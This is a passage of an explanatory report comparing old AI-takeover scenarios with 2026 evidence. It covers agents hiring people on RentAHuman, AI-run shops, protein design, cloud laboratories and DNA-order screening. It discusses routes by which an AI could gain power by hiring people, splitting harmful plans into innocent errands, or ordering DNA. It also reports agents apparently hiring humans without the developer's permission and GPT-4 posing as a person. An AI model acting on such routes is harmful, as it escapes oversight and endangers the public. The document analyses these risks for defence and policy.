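Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded all 303 public listings on 20 February. The listings had been posted over about two weeks. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings that offered about a million dollars. The other prices ranged from $1 to $1,000, and more than a third were under $10.

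Workers were plentiful. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and one listing drew 7,815 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar give a total of 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, but their breakdown by type of customer adds up to only 29,953. The difference of exactly 21,000 looks like a mistake, and the lower total fits the percentages printed beside it.

Very few of them got work. Many listings sought more than one worker, and the 303 together offered 12,049 places. The paper states that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4%, were filled or partly filled. That can hardly be right, because 168 listings were still open and the customers had cancelled another 50. The next sentence in the paper describes the 295 as individual hires, 194 of which came from just nine listings. The sensible reading is that customers had filled 295 places out of 12,049:

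295 ÷ 12,049 ≈ 2.4%.

Another part of the paper gives the figure as 0.8%, which is the rate without those nine listings. Even at the higher rate, there were about 1,800 registered workers for every place filled.

RentAHuman's homepage advertised 12,049 as its total number of "bounties", the site's word for jobs. Semafor's report of more than 11,000 job ads, taken from WIRED, probably comes from the same count. If so, the figure was for places for workers, and one request for 500 people to follow a social media account would have counted 500 times.

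Customers had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no place filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some customers get what they want during the application and then close the job without paying. In a single test, one of the two applied as a worker, followed an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof, but never heard back. A customer who had changed their mind or paid a worker privately could leave the same record, so the 35 listings are poor evidence of either widespread cheating or completed work.

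Mehta and Deshkumar count only 14 listings that required someone to be physically present. They give this as 8.3%, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6%. They may have meant 8.3% of the 168 open listings. Either share is small for a site whose slogan is about giving AI a body. Many of the other jobs were ordinary online piecework.

### Who was doing the hiring

The study found that 99 of the 303 listings, or 32.7%, came through programmatic channels. Of these, 52 used the site's interface for ordinary programs and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. The other 204 came through the website. RentAHuman assigns each account an identifier according to how it connects, so customers can't easily fake the channel.

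The channel doesn't show who decided to post the job. A person can write a listing and send it through either interface, or ask an AI model to post it and approve the wording. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this and look for further signs of automation. The busiest account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Some listings were near copies of one another. A few gave workers an address for results that only works on the customer's computer, a mistake a program might make but a person probably wouldn't. These are decent signs of automation, but a person could produce all of them with a short script. The site's own label doesn't help, since the customer was labeled "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones.

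The count could also err in the other direction, because an AI agent that operates a web browser would be included in the 204. The paper therefore calls 32.7% a lower bound. It is a lower bound on automated posting but not on AI employers, because nobody knows how many of the 99 had a person behind them.

Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, ran into this problem when he offered himself on RentAHuman for $5 an hour. No agent contacted him, so he began applying for jobs. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes what followed. Someone offering $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it never answered his application. An agent called Adi offered $110 for delivering flowers to Anthropic, and when Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. The delivery turned out to be a marketing stunt by a person promoting a startup. In two days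 Rogers earned nothing, and he paid for a taxi to collect some flyers that weren't there.

Unlike GPT-4, which had posed as a person, the man who placed this advertisement was happy for it to look like the work of a machine. The early writers don't seem to have expected an AI employer to be good publicity.

Some listings look less like stunts. An account named "Cursor Agent", after a popular program for writing code with AI, posted seven jobs in software and design. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a coding assistant may have been passing its work to humans without the developer's knowledge, but they can't rule out that the developer asked for it. The best-documented case of an agent paying for human labour without permission is still Fowler's grocery delivery, in which Instacart recruited the worker.

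The study also found fraud. Customers wanted email accounts opened in bulk, someone to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews, and a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them in person. The study's six categories of abuse add up to 35 listings, but it elsewhere gives a total of 51, so between 12% and 17% of listings were abusive. Older research cited in the study found that about 30% of jobs on the conventional site Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. The definitions differ, but the comparison gives no reason to think that AI customers made abuse more common.

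RentAHuman was still operating at the end of 2026. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* records that the founders told their investor they had moved on to collecting data for AI and robotics companies and running an AI-managed laundromat. By December, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles and addressed human customers as well as AI agents, but it gave no figure for completed tasks. Judging by the beer delivery, these deployments and the ordinary deliveries that agents order, software agents do seem to be hiring people for physical tasks, but nobody outside the company can estimate how often.

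### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a safety startup, has tested AI as an employer for longer than anyone else. It began with vending machines, to learn when AI systems would be able to acquire resources in the real world. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic partnered with Andon Labs to let its model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. By that August, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to have a person restock the shelves.

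The first agent gave products away, refused good offers and hallucinated that it had a body. Later models did better, and by the end of 2025 the best ones could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs post. The profit depended on reasonably friendly customers. Wall Street Journal reporters bankrupted one such machine by talking it into giving away its entire stock, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026).

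In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with staff. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, commissioned a mural, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reported that another Andon Labs agent, at a café in Stockholm, posted the listings, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers without human help. This is a far more convincing demonstration than the TaskRabbit test, because nobody had to rewrite the agent's reasoning or click for it.

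Managing people went less well. In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee for the first time, and headlines reported that an AI had fired a human. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged training, but took no contractual action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna then recommended a formal warning, and agreed to a dismissal only after more prompting. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

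In remarks to IEEE Spectrum quoted by Slashdot, Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, said it was almost as if he ran the store himself "and then there's an AI that has a checklist". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He still considered Luna a decent manager, mainly because it was flexible about time off.

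In 2014, a sceptic on LessWrong asked what an AI would control if it became the head of a company, and the shop comes close to a real test of that question. Luna controls purchases, prices and schedules, where suppliers and staff expect a manager to give orders. It has little power over anything contentious, and the clerk uses his own judgment about the rest. Andon Labs designed it that way, formally employing the staff and guaranteeing their pay, because it doesn't want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgment alone. Staff might obey an AI more if it could withhold their wages, but this experiment can't show how much more.

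Staff have also protected the businesses from their AI managers' mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the café's agent, Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, the baristas replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

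Both the San Francisco shop and the café have lost money. Less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. At that pace the money would run out in the spring of 2027, about two years before the lease ends. Rent and wages were a large part of the trouble at both businesses, so the agents could hardly afford to hire people, even though they found it easy to do.

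Newer models haven't solved this either. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Astra had the smallest average loss, $89. It made no sales but spent very little on advertising. A site selling funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Most human founders would also have lost money after three days, so the test is weak evidence about whether an AI could eventually build a profitable firm. It does suggest that an agent in late 2026 couldn't count on quickly earning enough to pay staff, which matters for scenarios in which an AI starts with nothing and gains power by hiring people.

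### What workers know, and who is liable

Many of the early scenarios relied on helpers who were gullible, desperate or afraid. Such helpers now look unnecessary for ordinary tasks. Thousands of people applied for single jobs on a website that openly advertised AI employers, and Luna's staff know that their manager is an AI. There were far fewer customers who paid and followed through than people willing to work.

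Workers who know that their employer is an AI may still not know what the work is for, and a dangerous plan depends on hiding its purpose. One automated account on RentAHuman paid workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The customer may only have wanted accurate hours, but the same request could be part of planning a burglary, and the worker would have no way to tell.

The lawyer writing in JURIST describes a possible misuse, in which someone tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked somewhere at night. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and its user see the combined result. Commenters in 2014 had proposed splitting up work this way, but coordinating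 everyone was one of the difficulties then. Software that posts a new listing every 28 seconds makes the coordination fairly easy. It doesn't help with jobs that can't be divided, or with jobs that require enough expertise for the worker to recognise the aim and refuse, as the baristas did when they were asked to put eggs in an oven.

If a hired worker unknowingly breaks the law, the person who gave the agent a criminal instruction can still be held responsible if the police can find them. JURIST's commentary describes a harder case, in which the user asked for something lawful and the agent came up with an unlawful way to do it. Criminal guilt generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, but the worker knew nothing of the crime, the user may not have foreseen it, and the agent isn't a legal person. A court could still find the user negligent in a civil case, but that depends on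 what the user should have foreseen.

Contracts raise a similar question, since an agent can't be a party to one. JURIST lists the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform as possible employers. Existing law may cover more of this than the commentary suggests. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows a person to form a contract by dealing with an automated program, and the obvious other party is whoever deployed the program. But an unpaid worker can have trouble finding out who that is. One account on RentAHuman, for example, used three names for 20 listings.

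Lawmakers have so far concentrated on companies that use AI to manage their own staff. *From Hire to Fire* describes the No Robot Bosses Act of 2024, a proposed federal law that would stop American employers from relying only on AI, and a New York City law that requires audits of some automated hiring tools. These rules suit a business such as Andon Market, where a known company signs the employment contracts. They suit a $10 errand for an anonymous account much less well, because the worker may not count as an employee. European courts still disagree even about whether Uber drivers are employees.

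Platforms are better placed to act. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for screening listings, such as looking for requests to move the conversation to another app. Tested on 303 listings, the rules caught 51 abusive ones and wrongly flagged one. The researchers had already labelled those listings when they wrote the rules, so the result overstates how well the rules work, and a careful criminal could evade them by rewording a request. Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend that the site tell workers truthfully whether a listing came from a person or a program. Banks and card companies also have some control, because wages still pass through them. When the JURIST writer signed up from Iran, RentAHuman replied that its jobs were not available in that country.

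## Ordering DNA and running experiments in remote laboratories

Only one of the five steps in Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario needed a hired helper. The others depended on proteins, a DNA supplier and molecular machines. DNA suppliers were already in business when he wrote. Software can now predict protein structures and design proteins, and an AI model has directed experiments in a robotic laboratory, but nobody has built the molecular machines.

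The table shows the state of each link in December 2026. It lists predicting a protein's shape separately from designing a protein because the famous breakthrough was in prediction, but the AI Yudkowsky described had to design proteins.

| Link | State in December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape | Routine since 2021 | In use |
| Designing a protein for a chosen job | Routine for simple jobs, trial and error for harder ones | In use |
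| Buying DNA by mail | An ordinary trade since before 2006 | Available |
| Getting the bench work done | An AI model has directed a robotic laboratory, with a lot of help from staff | Demonstrated |
| A molecular machine that takes instructions | A few simple devices that can build very little | None |
| Machines that build better machines | Nobody has made one | None |

### Predicting and designing proteins

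A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested predictions of these shapes every two years. Its organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In November 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, and they judged the problem largely solved for single proteins. DeepMind released the program in July 2021, and a year later its public database held predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

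The first link therefore arrived 14 years after Yudkowsky drafted his chapter. People who thought protein folding was beyond any computer were wrong. But AlphaFold relied on experiments, learning from about 170,000 structures that researchers had measured over half a century and placed in a public archive. A future AI could use the same archive, so the need for experimental data is no obstacle to the first link. It matters more for the later links, because no comparable archive of working molecular machines exists.

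Protein design began before anyone had solved protein structure prediction. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made Top7, a protein with a shape not known in nature. For years afterwards most designs failed. In 2023 the group published RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes much as image generators produce pictures. The group used it to design proteins that would stick to five chosen targets, and 19% of the designs tested worked, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the group's earlier method. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind.

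Binding to a target is one of the simpler things a protein can do. In 2025 Baker's group described enzymes, designed from scratch, that catalyze a multistep reaction. Developing them took repeated rounds of testing, and good natural enzymes are still faster.

Yudkowsky's AI, by contrast, has to get its sequences right without a laboratory. Suppose a machine needs ten different protein parts, each design has a 19% chance of working, and the failures are independent. If the AI orders one design for each part, the chance that all ten work is

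0.19¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 16 million.

If it orders 20 candidates for each part and somebody tests them all, the chance of finding at least one that works for every part is

(1 − 0.81²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 86%.

An AI that was right 99% of the time would have a 90% chance of succeeding without any testing, and Yudkowsky had something like that in mind. At the success rates people have achieved, the AI would have to test its designs in a laboratory to find out which ones work, and this would take much more bench work than the single mixing of vials he described.

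### Buying the DNA

A made-to-order gene cost around a dollar per letter of DNA in the mid-2000s and less than ten cents by the early 2020s. Some suppliers also accept orders directly from a customer's software, so an AI agent might not have to navigate a website.

Software was technically able to order DNA from early on. It is harder to find a public case in which an AI agent chose a supplier, paid, and had the DNA delivered without a person handling part of the order. Even in the most ambitious AI-directed biology project of early 2026, the laboratory's staff arranged for the DNA, so a higher grade would need better evidence.

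### The machines nobody has built

Chemists have made several devices that resemble parts of Yudkowsky's fourth link, the primitive machine that accepts instructions from outside. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular ring that travels along a thread and joins three amino acids in a fixed order, taking about 12 hours for each. A ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in living cells, adds several every second. In 2018 researchers in Munich built a tiny arm out of DNA that swings when a computer switches an electric field. The arm is probably the closest anyone has come to the beaker with a speaker attached, because it does take outside instructions. It can push a small particle, but it can't build another arm.

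The fifth link, in which each machine builds a better one, was controversial well before 2006. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularised the idea of molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects by placing molecules precisely. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that an assembler would need too many "fingers" in too small a space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that ribosomes and enzymes assemble molecules without fingers. Smalley answered in 2003 that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals.

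Drexler's reply is a good answer to the claim that molecular assembly is impossible, since every living cell does it. The reply gives much weaker support to the claim that such machinery could build almost anything, which the scenario requires. In 2006, the year Yudkowsky drafted his chapter, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become.

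Twenty years later, no experiment has settled the matter. The lack of progress is only weak evidence against the idea, since few laboratories have tried to build an assembler of Drexler's kind. It is stronger evidence that being able to predict protein structures doesn't quickly lead to nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined that step taking a week, but biologists have had AlphaFold 2 for more than five years, since 2021, and so far it has led to better proteins and not to nanotechnology. This doesn't refute his conditional claim, which was about an AI vastly more capable than the biologists.

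### Laboratories that take orders over the internet

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use remotely through software. A customer specifies an experiment, usually by choosing from a menu of operations or by writing code. The laboratory's software turns the request into commands for the instruments, and robots or technicians move the samples between them. The customer then downloads the measurements. Customers need to know which experiment to request, but they don't need hands-on laboratory skills.

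Scientists had connected software to laboratory robots before anyone sold this as a service. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported on Adam, a robot in Wales that generated hypotheses about which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes, then grew yeast to test them. Adam's equipment was built for one kind of question. Two Californian companies tried to offer a more general service. Transcriptic started in 2012. Emerald, founded in 2010 to develop drugs, opened its automated laboratory to outside customers a few years later.

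The companies hoped that scientists would rent laboratories as programmers rent servers, but growth was slower than they hoped. Experiments are much less uniform than computing jobs, and somebody has to prepare the samples and fix the robots. Transcriptic merged with another company in 2019 to become Strateos, which built an automated laboratory in San Diego with the drug company Eli Lilly. In 2021 Carnegie Mellon University announced that it would build a $40 million cloud laboratory with Emerald.

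A team at Carnegie Mellon connected a language model to laboratory equipment in 2023. Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight, Ben Kline and Gabe Gomes described their system, Coscientist, in Nature that December. It used GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals, write code and send commands to a robot that dispenses liquids. When a command for a new heating device failed, Coscientist looked up the device's manual and corrected the command. It also wrote instructions in the language that Emerald's laboratory uses.

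In the main demonstration, the researchers asked Coscientist in plain English to carry out two well-known chemical reactions. It looked up the conditions, chose from the chemicals on hand and programmed the robot. The products showed up in the analysis. People moved the plates between instruments, but the researchers reported that no person made the decisions. That is enough for a grade of "demonstrated", although any trained chemist could have done the same reactions from a textbook.

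A result from the same autumn shows why it matters who checks the output. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as instructed, but other chemists soon argued that the lab's software had misread the measurements and that none of the 41 materials was really new.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

The most advanced publicly known project of this kind connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The project studied cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins without living cells. Scientists break open bacteria, keep their protein-making machinery, and supply it with DNA and nutrients. The method is useful for testing proteins quickly, but it is expensive, and its many ingredients affect one another in ways that are hard to predict.

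GPT-5's task was to lower the cost per gram of a standard test protein that glows green. The glow makes the result easy to measure, so the problem suited an AI, which could try thousands of recipes and get a numerical result for each.

GPT-5 wrote its first designs from general knowledge alone. Each design filled the 384 tiny wells of a plastic plate with four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus controls. Robots added the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the data, wrote notes on what seemed to have worked, and designed the next plates.

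OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. The scientific paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives those figures as totals for the whole project, but counts 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the six rounds. The six rounds took six months, including two months for the last three.

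#### The check on each design

Language models can easily write an experiment that no robot could perform, so Ginkgo and OpenAI used a program to check every design before the laboratory ran it. It checked that the plate had the right layout and controls, that each mixture appeared the required number of times, that the ingredients were in stock, and that the volumes were within the allowed limits. They had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed.

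Only two of the 480 plates had basic flaws. In one, GPT-5 had tried to reduce a compulsory ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. The rate of about 0.4% covers only designs that had already passed the check, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 makes mistakes.

The check also limited GPT-5 to one kind of experiment. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that controlled the robots, and GPT-5 could only fill in recipes. Restricting a model to a fixed form has some of the same effect as screening experiments for danger, though that wasn't the check's purpose.

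#### What people did

Smith and colleagues report much more human work than preparing ingredients and loading and unloading the machines, which they say was most of what people did. Staff grew the bacteria and made the extract, and another company produced the DNA in bulk. When GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical mixtures were giving very different results, staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them, which brought the typical variation within a plate down to 17%. Staff bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, where a supplier existed. They selected promising recipes from the fourth round and tested them again by hand in larger tubes.

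Some of GPT-5's suggestions were good. Before it had access to the paper describing the previous record, it proposed several of the ingredients that had made that record possible. The model had been trained on a lot of biochemistry, so these ideas may not have been original, but a new member of a laboratory would get credit for them.

#### Where the 40% came from

The headline result was a cost of $422 per gram, against $698 for the previous record, which Olsen and colleagues had published in 2025. Yield rose by 27%. The two figures are related:

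cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein from that litre.

The earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams. GPT-5's cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams, so a litre of it must have cost about $1,283. The 40% reduction in cost per gram therefore came from a mixture that was about 23% cheaper and yielded 27% more.

GPT-5's share of the saving is harder to determine. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The standard workflow fixed the amounts of both at lower levels than Olsen and colleagues had used, so some of the saving probably came from the set-up and not from GPT-5's choices. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round. By then staff had improved both the extract and the DNA, and GPT-5 had gained access to a web browser, data-analysis tools and the paper on the previous record. Because these changes came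 together, nobody can tell which mattered most.

The comparison has two further problems. The $698 comes from another laboratory's published figures, and Ginkgo did not run the old recipe alongside the new ones. The $422 comes from larger tubes that people filled by hand, where proteins of this kind get more oxygen. In the robots' small wells, the same recipe made 0.29 grams per litre, hardly more than the roughly 0.25 that Olsen and colleagues had reported. A different GPT-5 recipe made 0.72 grams per litre in the small wells, though results varied widely between repeats.

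These results were all for one protein. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve others, a standard test detected six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other proteins or other cell-free systems, and that the work still needed experienced people.

None of these objections changes the grade much. An AI model designed thousands of physical experiments, a laboratory carried them out, and the model used the results to improve its next designs. For the bench-work link, this is a better demonstration than Coscientist's, because the problem was open and the work went on for months. But the conditions were favorable, since the laboratory's owner was a partner in the project and its staff were trying to make the AI succeed. The project did not test how a laboratory would respond to a request from an unknown agent with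 a payment card. There seems to be no public report of an AI system running experiments in a laboratory against its operators' wishes, and no harm has been recorded so far.

### A trial with novices

Most people who worry about AI and biology imagine a person with bad intentions and little training getting instructions from a chatbot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives novices that kind of help, in the largest public trial of its type.

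They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet with all AI tools blocked. The companies' safety filters were off. The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for four hours a day, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had safety training, but nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to choose.

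The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous virus. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference well within what chance would produce.

This result is easy to overstate because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters had also expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting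 a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%, a factor of about 2.1, so the trial does not exclude an effect of that size. It does rule out a success rate anywhere near 40% for people of this kind using these models, which is the more reassuring finding.

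The smaller measures mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, although it remains possible that AI had no effect.

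Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less than they first believed, while those without it became surer that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone work teaches certain laboratory skills better than text does. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to choose, and novices were unlikely to notice.

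That last weakness may not have lasted, because the models dated from the middle of 2025, apart from two that arrived near the end of the trial, and were several generations old by December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But they had also spared participants the work of setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, and had simplified some of the tasks, so success in the trial would not have meant that someone could do the whole job alone.

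The trial also tested a different arrangement from Yudkowsky's. His helper mixes vials under conditions the AI specifies and doesn't need to understand the plan. In the trial, the novices decided what to ask, whether to believe the answer, and when to give up, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. An AI that directed a person step by step and asked for photographs might do better. It could also hire somebody with training, which would remove most of the novices' problems. The Ginkgo project succeeded partly because the people working with GPT-5 were professionals who knew what to change when it flagged inconsistent results.

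### Screening the orders

DNA suppliers are the only place in Yudkowsky's chain where companies and governments have deliberately built a checkpoint. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they also check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff investigate before shipping anything.

In 2002 scientists announced that they had made a virus from its published sequence. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private groups responded by writing screening software, which DNA suppliers adopted voluntarily in the mid-2000s. These first defences appeared at about the same time as Yudkowsky's chapter, but worries about people, not AI, prompted them. The American government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was also voluntary.

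President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made AI an official reason for screening. The order led to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology while keeping the benefits. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened. The government planned to introduce the requirements in two stages, in April 2025 and October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

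President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and in May he told the same White House office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether a replacement existed. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

#### The 2026 policy

The new policy is stricter than the old framework, but it won't be fully in force until October 2027. Recipients of federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The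 old framework relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to the CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The 2024 framework dealt with their sale. The new policy generally requires the machines to block each job until approved screening software has cleared it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

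The customer check seems particularly relevant to AI. An agent has no laboratory, employer or publication record, so it would need either a real customer's cooperation or a convincing false identity. In the TaskRabbit test, an invented name was enough to hire someone for an odd job. A supplier that has to verify its customers and answer to federal investigators should be harder to satisfy. An AI might still be able to order DNA, but it would depend more on people, who would have more to lose than a TaskRabbit worker.

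The policy's authority comes from federal funding, so it does not bind private buyers who receive none. Two bills in Congress, one in each chamber, would extend screening to the whole American market. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. Major American suppliers, which already pay for screening, support a general requirement and want their competitors to pay too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. A law would also be harder for a later president to undo.

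#### Rules elsewhere

The European Union is also trying to legislate. The European Commission says that national screening rules differ or don't exist, and its proposed Biotech Act would replace them with common ones. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, these would cover certain high-risk products and benchtop synthesizers, and an advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. Screening is a small part of a large bill to make European biotechnology more competitive. The bill was still a proposal in April 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) summarised it.

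Britain and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives, but adoption is uneven worldwide. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, think this is usually because governments have not yet considered screening, rather than because of opposition. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters but less so for suppliers that sell only at home.

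Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also supported the trial by Hong and colleagues, has published targets for 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want legitimate scientists to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily, and enough secrecy that a criminal couldn't work out which suppliers might be careless. The secrecy is sensible, but it leaves the public little basis for judging how well screening works. Under the new American policy, NIST is supposed to test both the software and the suppliers, if it has the money.

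## Making money and moving prices in financial markets

An AI would need money to buy synthetic DNA or hire people, and early writers often expected it to raise that money by trading. Five of the 33 contributions to Grace's 2014 discussion involved financial markets. In May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in The Independent that one could imagine AI "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders".

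A second forecast was that software could disrupt markets, whether or not anyone profited. In January 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the public whether trading firms with similar automated strategies might all lose money at once and cause large price swings. Writers often merge the two forecasts, but making money and disrupting markets require nearly opposite abilities. A profitable trader tries to buy without pushing the price up and sell without pushing it down. A program that is bad at making money can still cause a crash by placing very large orders with poor judgment.

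Economists have a standard objection to the first forecast. If a pattern showed that a share would rise tomorrow, traders who noticed it would buy today, raising the price until the pattern was no longer profitable. Some profit has to remain, or nobody would look for patterns, but it goes to whoever finds them first and trades most cheaply. An AI would therefore have to beat the world's best-equipped traders at something, after costs.

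The Medallion fund, run by the mathematicians and programmers of Renaissance Technologies, earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. But its managers limited its size because larger trades would have moved prices against them, so even an excellent trading program may not be able to keep multiplying its money for long.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

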